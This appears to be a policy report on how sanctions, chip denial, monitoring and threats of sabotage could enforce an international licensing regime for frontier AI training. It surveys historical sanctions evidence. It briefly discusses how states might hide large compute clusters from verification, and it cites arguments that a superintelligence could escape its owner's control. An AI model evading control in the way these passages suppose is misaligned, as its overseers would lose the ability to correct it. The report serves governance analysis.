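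Bessent's account of the chip limit was hard to follow. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes him as saying that Trump did not want China to have any Nvidia chips "above H100s". A week later Bessent said China could buy the H200, a more capable chip, under licence. The Straits Times reported that by then he was also playing down the quarrel and said officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions.

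Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, barring it from buying American-made semiconductors (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Six other companies joined the list with it (Pereira, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). A foreign government could draw opposite lessons from this. Four agencies had wanted the penalty for months without getting it, which suggests that one department can protect a target for a long time. But the listing came ten days after Bessent complained publicly, so the open quarrel may have helped bring it about. Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned amid a scandal over the company's ties to Megaspeed, so it's hard to tell how much Bessent's complaint mattered.

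The penalty in this case fell on one company, and the United States could impose it without asking any ally. If a single department could delay it for months, a target would reasonably expect a longer delay when the penalty fell on a large trading partner and needed the consent of several governments. The sanctions laws suggested earlier, with their 30-day deadline, would reduce the risk of delay if they also named the official who must act.

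### Automatic penalties and false alarms

A fully automatic penalty would take the decision away from ministers. The United States has tried something close to this, but domestic interests weakened the sanctions within months. The Glenn Amendment, a 1994 law, required the president to impose sanctions on any state outside the recognised nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device. President Bill Clinton imposed them on India in May 1998, two days after its first tests. Pakistan saw this and still tested later that month. Congress exempted credits for farm exports in July, in time for American growers to compete for a sale of wheat to Pakistan, and by October it had given the president power to waive most of the other penalties.

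India had announced its tests, so nobody had to worry about punishing it by mistake. A coalition would often have less certain evidence of an unlicensed run. Suppose each of ten members has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to punish a real violation and a 10 per cent chance of wanting to punish a false alarm. If they decide independently, the choice of voting rule has these effects:

| Rule | Chance of sanctions after a real violation | Chance of sanctions after a false alarm |
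| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten must vote to punish | 35% | Almost zero |
| Seven must vote to punish | 99% | Almost zero |
| Sanctions follow unless all ten vote to stop them | Almost 100% | 65% |

The rule in the last row is stricter than the Iranian one, under which the Council could have stopped sanctions with nine votes and no veto. Requiring seven votes looks much better than either extreme, in line with Aambø's simulations of joint retaliation. But the table understates the risk of false alarms, because members that share intelligence can all be wrong together. Several governments accepted the same mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

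False alarms also become more common when the coalition watches many sites. Suppose it monitors 1,000 large data centres, one of which is hosting an unlicensed run. Its system has an 80 per cent chance of flagging that site and a 1 per cent chance of flagging each of the others. On average, it will flag about ten innocent sites, so more than 90 per cent of its warnings will be false. Imposing sanctions after every warning would mostly punish states that had done nothing wrong and would soon persuade other members to leave.

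A second, independent check with the same error rates would cut the false share to about 14 per cent, but it would also lower the chance of catching the guilty site from 80 to 64 per cent. With π at 0.6, the expected loss from training would then be 96, and the threat would fail. If the coalition imposed sanctions automatically after both checks and this raised π to 0.9, the expected loss would be 144. The threat therefore stays credible with the extra check only if the coalition acts reliably on the result.

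Penalties could also start small. After one warning, members might automatically pause deliveries of new chips to the suspected site and resume them if inspectors found nothing. Trade and banking sanctions would need a second finding and perhaps seven votes. An innocent state would lose a few weeks of deliveries, and the coalition could compensate it. But a guilty state that already had its chips would lose little from the pause, and it could still hope that the vote on further sanctions would fail.

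A refusal to admit inspectors would make a clearer trigger than an estimate of FLOP. If sanctions followed automatically when a member missed the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for opening a suspected site, the others wouldn't have to agree on how efficiently the chips had run or how dangerous the model was. An innocent state could avoid punishment by letting the inspectors in. Some innocent states would still refuse, for example to protect military secrets in the same building. The coalition could let them use inspectors from a country they trust, or equipment that measures only the computing, but it would have to agree on those arrangements before the first suspected violation. The two leading powers could still block the inspection itself, so the draft would have to let someone other than its Executive Council order it.

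## Could sanctions outweigh the gain from training, and arrive in time?

Even if the coalition has settled its disputes in advance and the target is certain that the coalition will punish any run it detects, the threat can fail because the penalty is too small or comes too late. In the running example, the target would lose 250 under sanctions. If it halved that loss by stockpiling parts and materials, an 80 per cent chance of detection would make its expected loss only 100, no more than it gains by training.

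Sanctions also need time to add up to a large loss. Suppose the loss of 250 builds up at 5 a month over 50 months. A target certain of punishment would still train if it expected the sanctions to last less than 25 months. If it put the probability of punishment, π, at 0.6, the sanctions would have to last about 42 months to deter it.

### How long the coalition has to act

Large training runs in recent years have often lasted up to about 90 days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that training runs for notable models have lengthened by about 20 per cent a year since 2010. At that rate, a 90-day run would take 108 days a year later, giving a coalition only 18 more days to act.

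A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at half its nominal speed for 90 days would perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. It would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 in under six hours, well before the draft's 24-hour deadline for opening a suspected site. So a coalition can't expect to interrupt a run on such a cluster before the run crosses the ceiling, though it might interrupt one aiming several hundred times higher before it finishes.

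It has more time if the developer must first build somewhere to put the chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, while the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take 12. The earlier cases in this report give some idea of how quickly sanctions could follow:

| Step | Time taken |
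| --- | --- |
| Building a frontier data centre | About 4 months at the fastest |
| A large training run | Up to about 3 months |
| Agreeing on sanctions | 30 days from proposal to adoption for the EU's ban on Russian oil; 30 days from trigger to return for UN sanctions on Iran |
| Putting them into force | At once for the Iran sanctions; 6 to 8 months for the oil ban |
| Doing serious harm | At least 3 months for an oil embargo on Italy, by the League of Nations' estimate |

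Suppose a state starts a 90-day run on chips it already has. If the coalition detects the run after 30 days and needs another 30 to agree on sanctions, the sanctions have 30 days to work, about a third of the time the League's experts thought an oil embargo would need. If the state has to build the data centre first and satellites spot the construction after two months, the sanctions have about four months to work after the coalition agrees.

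Late sanctions can still deter, since a target that will lose 250 next year has almost as much reason to hold back as one that will lose it next month. Lateness matters most if the finished system weakens the sanctions. A state might use the system to replace imports or threaten coalition members, and so avoid the loss it expected before training.

### Finding the run

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). These sites are recognisable by their cooling towers, which other buildings of that size rarely have. The coolers for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and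 Barten warn that their limit rests on that single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. They think a state could generate this much power secretly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce comparable amounts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could hide a cluster of that size under the sea, but large runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult under water. Disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building would be easier. Spies and whistleblowers might still expose either kind of site.

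A satellite image also can't show what the chips are doing. A state could switch large data centres from serving ordinary customers to an unlicensed training run without changing the buildings. Inspectors inside could notice the switch quickly, but only if the state had agreed to admit them.

### Breakout time and the chips that already exist

Breakout time depends mainly on whether the state already has the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time under their draft agreement may be too short for others to intervene, because the draft allows existing chips to keep running at monitored sites. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI models, and it relies on verification and the will to enforce the agreement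 to make up for the shorter warning.

Tracking only new chips wouldn't be enough. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the world's total. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A tenth of those would be enough for the 90-day run above if they matched the H100.

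The number of chips needed may also fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that rate continued, a task that takes 100,000 H100s today would take fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, and the site might no longer be detectable by satellite.

A pause can shorten breakout time even if methods don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The weaker country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. If it resumed a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years,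 5.7 months.

Gan compares this catch-up time with the time others take to detect the breach and respond. If detection took five months, agreement one, and serious economic harm three, sanctions would need nine months. That would be soon enough for a breach at the start of the pause but too late for one a year into it. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts. In the same scenario, a leader that did nothing for a full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced stage first after restarting, so late sanctions matter only if a temporary lead is itself very valuable.

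### Once the model exists

Once training ends, the coalition has to compel the target to give up a model it already has. A finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to other sites, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors who confirm that a cluster has shut down still can't confirm that nobody has kept a copy. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, partly because it would otherwise have to control other uses of chips as well as training, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

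The target also loses more by complying after the run than before it. In the earlier version of the example, the system was worth 150 and cost 50 to build, for a gain of 100. After the run, the target has already spent the 50, so giving up the model means losing the full 150. Sanctions just large enough to deter the run are therefore too small to make the target give up the model.

The target also has to believe that giving in will end the sanctions. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance of suffering the full 250 if it keeps the model, and a 20 per cent chance even if it deletes every copy. Deleting the model then reduces its expected loss by only (0.8 − 0.2) × 250 = 150, which is no more than the model is worth. Sanctions could continue after deletion because members that can't verify it will disagree about whether to lift them. Sanctions at this stage may still be worthwhile to warn the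 next developer or slow the target's next run.

### Making the run itself harder

Around 1960 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens a loss afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which makes the action less likely to succeed or more expensive. Cutting off chips, servicing and cloud access can both punish and deny. A coalition can also begin denial before anyone breaks a rule, so denial doesn't depend on detecting the training run in time.

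The three measures work at different speeds. A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, stopping a training run already under way. Refusing to sell chips prevents new clusters from being built but doesn't affect existing ones. Refusing to service chipmaking machines is the slowest, since the factories run until parts wear out and the chips they have already sold keep working for years.

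Denial can make up for a weak threat. Suppose an embargo doubles the target's cost of training from 50 to 100, which cuts its gain to 50. The coalition then needs a π of only 0.25 to make the target indifferent between training and not training, which is where the target's π started before it read the coalition's declaration. If the embargo tripled the cost, the target would gain nothing by training and the coalition wouldn't need a threat.

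But an embargo already in force leaves less trade to cut off later. If it lowers L from 250 to 150, the necessary π is about 0.42, still below the 0.5 needed without any embargo. Domestic chips can reverse this result. If the target can make its own chips, so that the embargo raises its cost only from 50 to 60, its gain is still 90. With L at 150, π would then have to exceed 0.75, so the embargo would have weakened the coalition's threat.

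Denying chips is therefore most useful against a country that has few and can't produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten think controls on new chips are technically sufficient today, because a coalition could in the worst case halt production at the handful of factories that make them, and nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. They don't assess the legal and commercial obstacles. China is the hard case because it has its own chip industry, and Bessent attributed its weak demand for American H200s to growing domestic supply.

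### How much would the target gain?

So far the gain from training has been 100 or a little more, but some people expect it to be almost unlimited. If the chance of detection is 80 per cent and detection always leads to punishment, a loss of 250 deters a government that expects to gain less than 200. For a government that expects to gain 1,000, the loss from sanctions would have to be more than 1,250.

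*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the case for racing in order to criticise it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. Advocates of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is already racing to build it or probably will. If all four are true, a government that gives in to sanctions risks its independence to protect its trade.

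*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the idea of a decisive military advantage and draws the opposite conclusion. It assumes that the first artificial superintelligence would give a state such an advantage, that states are rational and put their own survival first, and that they understand what is at stake. A nuclear power would then see a rival's project as a threat to its own existence and might attack the project. An AI strong enough to defeat the world's armies would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and competition would leave little time to prevent this. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

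Each side of the disagreement ranks the possible outcomes differently. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of two rival states. The columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Outcome for the state | Racing view, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | Gan | Katzke and Futerman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3.2 | 2 |
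| Both race | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the racing view, and in Gan's model before any monitoring, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to. With their numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think that an agreement would need little enforcement, and that the fear of war might be enough.

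Much of the difference between Gan and *The Manhattan Trap* comes from how dangerous they assume a lone run is for the state that carries it out. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and sole control of the new technology at a further 4, and gives a lone run a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance were above 34 per cent, racing alone would be worth less than mutual restraint, and Gan's game would also become a trust dilemma. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the exact threshold means little. But the example shows how two governments with fairly similar views of AI could need very different amounts of enforcement.

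The argument for restraint is strongest against people who claim both that superintelligence would be all-powerful and that racing to build it is safe. It is weaker as a prediction, because it holds only if every capable government shares the same fear at the same time. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is 90 per cent confident that it could control a superintelligence, but sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. The United States builds it because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Trust in China's restraint would change that decision, but sanctions on the United States probably wouldn't.

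Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain complete domination. If they are right, G is smaller than advocates of racing think, and ordinary penalties are more likely to exceed it.

### What governments seemed to believe in 2026

Both arguments about decisive power assume that leaders take it seriously, and the public record of 2026 is mixed on whether they do. The countries behind the September Call were worried enough to want verification, but they proposed no penalties. The US government spoke of "super intelligence" but also licensed sales of H200 chips to China. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would rule the world would be very unlikely to let its main rival buy the means to build one. The limited understandings that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen also don't look like a deal between leaders who each thought the other's next training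 run might destroy them.

IFP, an American policy institute, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using Washington's AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that both sides already understand the danger and can largely trust each other to act on it. If that were true, neither would need to prepare much.

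Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, but the simplest reading is that in 2026 most governments regarded advanced AI as very valuable and somewhat dangerous, and did not expect a single training run to decide who ruled the world. Sanctions are most likely to work on governments with these beliefs, because they see the gain from training as positive but limited. A breakthrough could quickly change these beliefs, and might increase the fear of losing a race as much as the fear of AI itself.

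### Which targets could sanctions deter?

A non-member that imports its chips is the most promising target. It would have to buy thousands of chips and build a data centre over at least four months, and the coalition could refuse to supply the chips as soon as it saw the plans. A country far behind the leaders would also probably gain less from training. If the country rented chips abroad instead, the coalition would have less warning, but the cloud company could end the run by closing the account.

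A company in a cooperative member state has more to fear from its own government, which can act the same day. Domestic penalties can also plausibly exceed the commercial gain the company expects.

A member that cheats already has large clusters, so its breakout time is short even though inspectors may notice quickly. A member could also withdraw in order to train. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, compared with 12 in the MIRI draft, because an outsider might acquire enough chips to rival the leading signatories, who would need to leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison. It makes joining less risky for a nervous government, but it also gives the coalition eight months less to prepare sanctions against a departing member that plans to train.

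### When the United States or China breaks the rules

Either leading power could begin a large run with chips it already owns. Finke, who assumes that members can't remotely switch off each other's chips, thinks a great power would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect its reputation. A good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, but he is uncertain whether they would.

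Sanctions on the United States would target the country that issues the world's main reserve currency and protects several of the partners the coalition would need. Those partners do have strong leverage over chip supply. If TSMC stopped making chips for American companies, that could limit the next generation of American clusters, but it would have little effect on a training run using existing ones. Taiwan would also risk losing the American support it relies on against China.

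China is exposed in other ways, but the United States and its partners have already withheld EUV machines and many advanced chips. Most of the remaining pressure would have to come from general trade and finance, where coalition members have more to lose. China could also restrict rare earth exports again, as it did in 2025.

Suppose sanctions would cost a leading power 150 and the members 80. Even if punishment were certain, the power's expected loss would be only 120, so π would have to exceed 0.83 to deter a gain of 100. In the earlier example, the members valued punishment at 30 and would lose another 25 by backing down. That total of 55 is well below the 80 that sanctions would cost them, so they wouldn't impose sanctions, and the target could work this out.

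The other leading power could respond more believably by resuming its own training. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a breach gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it wants to carry out the threat. The violator's payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0 if its rival finds out in time, so a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. But carrying out the threat restarts the race that the agreement was supposed to stop. With that chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would also have a 68 per cent chance of not being caught in time.

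This response works less well the more alike the two countries are. If the weaker one had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. (Finke cites an actual American lead over China of around seven months.) In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive for both countries to accept after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, which suggests that cheaper inspection may restrain the two powers more than additional sanctions would.

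### Threats of sabotage and force

Because sanctions are slow, some proposals back them with sabotage or military action, as the MIRI draft does with its Protective Actions. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a broader arrangement called Threat of Sabotage, in which countries hold back because each expects its rivals to interfere with a dangerous project. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the same year.

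Successful sabotage is a form of denial because it removes the gain before the target can benefit from it. One country can also carry it out without waiting for a vote. Suppose the stockpiling target faces sanctions that would cost it 125, with π at 0.6. Its expected loss is only 60, so it trains. If it also believed that sabotage had more than a one-in-three chance of ruining a detected run, the two threats together would deter it.

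This depends on rivals being able to observe and disrupt one another's projects. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists, yet weak enough for foreign governments to do both. They think this is plausible for now because a frontier run uses thousands of chips, but they aren't sure it would last. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as moderate, and lower than if the United States raced for dominance.

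Past attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them but did not end them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran installed more. A delay could be more useful in AI if the coalition used it to negotiate, but a developer that expected another attack would have reason to hide its chips and hurry.

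A threat of force is most credible against a weak target, which is also the kind of target that chip denial works best against. Against a nuclear power, coalition members would have to accept some risk of nuclear retaliation, and the target would know how reluctant they were to do so. Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think a state might attempt a limited attack on a rival's data centres if it expected the conflict to stay small. Cyber or conventional weapons could make this more tempting because they seem less likely to provoke a nuclear response. Each government could misjudge how far the other would escalate.

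Adding force can also make the sanctions less effective. Members that oppose military action may refuse to share intelligence or to find a violation if they think another member will use the finding to justify a strike. The target may treat the first sanctions as a warning of an attack and speed up its training run. A coalition could reduce these risks if its members promised not to use force during an inspection or the first round of sanctions, but the state most afraid of the run would have the least reason to keep that promise as the run neared completion.

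## How often have threatened and joint sanctions worked?

Governments threatened or imposed economic sanctions at least 1,400 times between 1945 and 2005. Estimates of the success rate range from about 4 to 56 per cent, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as a sanction or a success. These rates measure how often targets gave in, not how often senders carried out their threats, so none of them measures credibility.

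### What the main datasets count

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender (the state or group imposing the sanctions) got its way, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. An episode in which the sender fully achieved its aim could therefore count as a failure if the sanctions played only a minor part (4 × 2 = 8). By this test, 34 per cent of sanctions succeeded. The rate was 51 per cent for modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 per cent for weakening a rival's military or forcing a major change of policy.

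In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) reviewed an earlier edition of the same data, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender wanted, did so after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and had no more credible reason for conceding. Of the other 35, he concluded that force had decided 18, that the target had made no real concession in eight, and that six were commercial disputes. He left three undecided.

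The Suez crisis of 1956 shows how hard it can be to tell whether sanctions caused a government to back down. Britain and France gave up their invasion of Egypt after the United States had put financial pressure on them and the Soviet Union had threatened them with nuclear attack. Hufbauer and colleagues count this as a success for sanctions, while Pape attributes it to the Soviet threat. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* agrees with Hufbauer and colleagues. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, debated Pape's recoding with him, but he kept to his conclusion in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

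Pape's standard seems right for a target the coalition would never fight, such as a nuclear power, because sanctions would have to work by themselves. It is too strict for a weaker state that might also face sabotage or attack, because sanctions would only have to add to the pressure.

A newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), also includes threats that nobody carried out. Of its 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, 567 never went beyond a threat (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014). The fourth release of the Global Sanctions Data Base, from 2025, lists 1,547 sanctions that governments imposed between 1950 and 2023, but no bare threats. Its compilers judge success separately for each aim the sender declared, so one case can be a partial success on human rights and a failure on regime change. They rely largely on official statements, and officials have reasons to call their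 own sanctions successful. In the first release, they found that the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell.

| Dataset | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 174 episodes, 1914–2000 | The sender at least partly got its way and sanctions contributed | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | A significant concession with no better explanation | 4%, or 6% of the 85 cases he considers valid |
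| TIES, strict | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | The target gave in partly or fully | 27%, or 37.5% of known outcomes |
| TIES, broad | The same | As above, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41%, or 56% of known outcomes |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | 1,547 sanctions, 1950–2023 | The sender achieved a declared aim | Scored aim by aim |

Much of the gap arises because Hufbauer and colleagues also considered whether sanctions deserved credit for the outcome, while the TIES outcome codes record only what the target did. If Hufbauer and colleagues had scored only whether the sender got its way, their rate would have been 54 per cent, very close to the highest TIES figure.

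The datasets also cover different kinds of dispute. Trade disputes make up 48 per cent of the TIES cases, while Pape excludes them. A demand to abandon a frontier model is more like a nuclear or military dispute than a trade dispute, so a success rate of 30 per cent or less is probably the better guide for sanctions that a coalition has had to impose.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Governments mostly impose sanctions in the hard cases. Imagine that 50 governments want to start a forbidden programme, and a coalition has said it will punish any that do. Half believe the threat and never start. The coalition then threatens the other 25 by name, and 10 of them stop. It imposes sanctions on the remaining 15, and three give in.

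A researcher who studied only imposed sanctions would find three successes out of 15, or 20 per cent. Including explicit threats would raise that to 13 out of 25, or 52 per cent. But the threat has restrained 38 of the 50 governments, or 76 per cent. The gap is a selection effect, since the better a threat deters, the fewer and more stubborn the targets left to punish. Alliances present a similar problem because attackers tend to test the weak ones.

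The TIES data partly fit this account. Of the 576 successes on the broad definition, 262 came before the sender had imposed any sanctions. If we count unknown outcomes as failures, the success rate of threats was between 19 and 46 per cent. The upper figure is the 262 divided by the 567 cases that ended as threats, and it is too high because it leaves out threats that failed and led to sanctions. The lower figure would be right if the sender had made a threat first in all 1,412 cases.

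Hufbauer and colleagues report that nine of their 11 threat-only cases succeeded. This figure has the same flaw in a worse form, because the group includes only threats that the sender never carried out and so omits nearly all the threats that failed. The researchers add that these targets were probably inclined to change course anyway. The successes are also open to dispute. One is the League of Nations' 1925 warning to Greece over border fighting with Bulgaria, but Pape points out that the League's Council had rejected economic sanctions in favour of a naval demonstration.

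The TIES figures also give a rough idea of how often senders follow through on their threats. No concession is recorded in 305 of the 567 threat-only cases, and senders imposed sanctions in 845 other cases. If a threat had preceded all of those sanctions, senders would have carried out about 73 per cent of the threats that failed to win a concession. Some sanctions came without warning, so the real share was probably lower. Most senders were also single governments, often the United States, and so had no partners to persuade.

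None of these datasets can measure the kind of threat a licensing coalition would make. The United States threatens by law to sanction any state that sponsors terrorism or explodes a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues sensibly count such standing threats only when a state is in breach, because counting every compliant country as a success would make threats look far more effective than they are. A pledge to sanction unlicensed training would also be a standing threat, so any government it deterred would be missing from the record.

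### Does it help to act together?

Studies of joint sanctions have reached results that look contradictory, partly because they measured different things. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin used 99 cases to examine what persuades other states to join in, rather than whether the target gives in. She found more cooperation when the leading state accepted heavy costs itself and when it worked through an international institution.

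Two cases from the early 1980s illustrate her argument. In 1982 Britain persuaded the European Community to ban imports from Argentina after the invasion of the Falkland Islands, while the members were also bargaining over the Community's budget. Ireland and Italy dropped out a month later. The United States had much less success in winning European support against a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. It had ended its own grain embargo against the Soviet Union in 1981, to the relief of American farmers, and then asked the Europeans to give up their pipeline contracts. Hufbauer and colleagues say the pipeline sanctions badly disturbed the NATO alliance. Washington's November 2026 rule on rented chips is closer to the pipeline sanctions, since it puts much of the cost on data-centre owners in other countries.

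Other scholars looked at whether the target gave in, and some found that sanctions succeeded less often when the countries imposing them cooperated more. Daniel Drezner (2000) attributed this mainly to weak enforcement. Governments that had agreed to impose sanctions later let their firms gradually resume business with the target, and the target learned to wait. When an international organisation backed the sanctions, cooperation no longer made them less likely to succeed.

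Anne Miers and Clifton Morgan (2002) explained the same result by the number of issues in dispute. If all the senders want one thing, any concession brings the target closer to what they all want. If they want several things, the target can satisfy some senders and leave the rest isolated. A state accused of unlicensed training might offer the United States tighter controls on chip smuggling and offer Europe access for its inspectors, while continuing to train the model. A coalition would reduce this risk by demanding only that the training run stop.

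When Navin Bapat and Morgan repeated the comparison with TIES data in 2009, joint sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. In the later version of the data, 51 per cent of joint sanctions and 31 per cent of unilateral ones succeeded on the strict definition. The findings of Hufbauer and colleagues have also become more favourable to cooperation. In their second edition, cooperation was associated with failure, but in the third its average level is the same in successes and failures, at 2.1 on a scale of 1 to 4. For the most ambitious aims, cooperation is higher in successes than in failures, averaging 2.9 against 2.4 when the sender wanted to weaken the target's military and 2.5 against 1.8 for other major changes of policy.

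Leaders mostly look for partners when the aim is difficult, and this can make joint sanctions look worse than they are. In the following invented figures, joint action helps in both easy and hard disputes:

| | Joint sanctions | Unilateral sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy disputes | 12 successes out of 20 (60%) | 40 out of 80 (50%) |
| Hard disputes | 24 out of 80 (30%) | 3 out of 20 (15%) |
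| All disputes | 36 out of 100 (36%) | 43 out of 100 (43%) |

The older data consisted largely of prominent disputes, many of them hard, while TIES added hundreds of smaller ones, so the two could easily produce different results. The last row alone would suggest that partners make sanctions less effective.

Institutional backing is the most consistent predictor of success. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues suspected that earlier results were mixed because researchers had left out threats and because findings depended on the statistical model, so they analysed threats and imposed sanctions separately and tried many combinations of variables. The summary *Institutions and Severe Costs Predict Sanctions Success at All Stages* reports that two factors, an institution's involvement and severe costs to the target, predicted success both before and after sanctions began.

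The evidence is less consistent on whether sanctions that cost the target more are more likely to succeed. Hufbauer and colleagues find that, excluding Iraq after 1990, successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 per cent of its national product on average and failed ones 1.6 per cent. Pape found no significant relationship between cost and success, but he accepted only five cases as successes, so he could hardly have detected one. His best evidence is Iraq, which lost 48 per cent of its national product and still did not give in.

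These results suggest that, for a licensing coalition, the number of states that sign matters less than whether an institution exists to hold them to their commitments. They don't show that creating one would be enough. Governments tend to bring in an institution when they already agree, so that agreement may explain some of the institution's apparent effect.

### Nuclear programmes that never began

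The closest precedent for a standing threat against dangerous technology is the American effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off most economic and military aid to states that acquired certain equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two routes to a bomb. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that these laws made the threat of sanctions credible. He finds that sanctions have since failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one.

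Miller avoided the gap in the sanctions datasets by studying which states started weapons programmes and which did not, instead of counting sanctions. Brown University's profile of his research, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since. The more a state depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. This also explains why sanctions did so badly once imposed. States that relied on American trade and aid, and understood the law, had good reason not to start. The states that did start had little to lose in their dealings with Washington, or had begun before the threat existed.

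In the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the two sides had been on cordial terms and 19 per cent where they had been hostile. Only nine of nearly fifty attempts against hostile targets succeeded, and seven of those nine involved military force or the threat of it. Friendly targets have more trade and aid to lose. The National Interest argues that they also expect fewer future quarrels, so they worry less that giving in once will invite further demands. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* similarly proposes that existing foreign aid makes a threat of sanctions more effective.

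The decline in new programmes may have other causes. States that depend on the United States often also have its military protection, so they have less need of a bomb. Supplier countries also tightened their nuclear export rules in the 1970s, which made programmes harder to start even without a threat of sanctions. But South Korea and Taiwan started programmes before 1976 despite having American protection, so protection alone can't explain the change. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald called Miller's emphasis on sanctions convincing and well supported.

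### South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and North Korea

In the early 1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor, Canada delayed the sale of another, and South Korea cancelled the French purchase in early 1976. This is one of the five successes that Pape accepts, though he finds the reasons for the outcome unclear. The United States also had about 40,000 troops in the country, and American officials warned that the whole security relationship was at stake, so South Korea may have feared losing the troops more than the financing.

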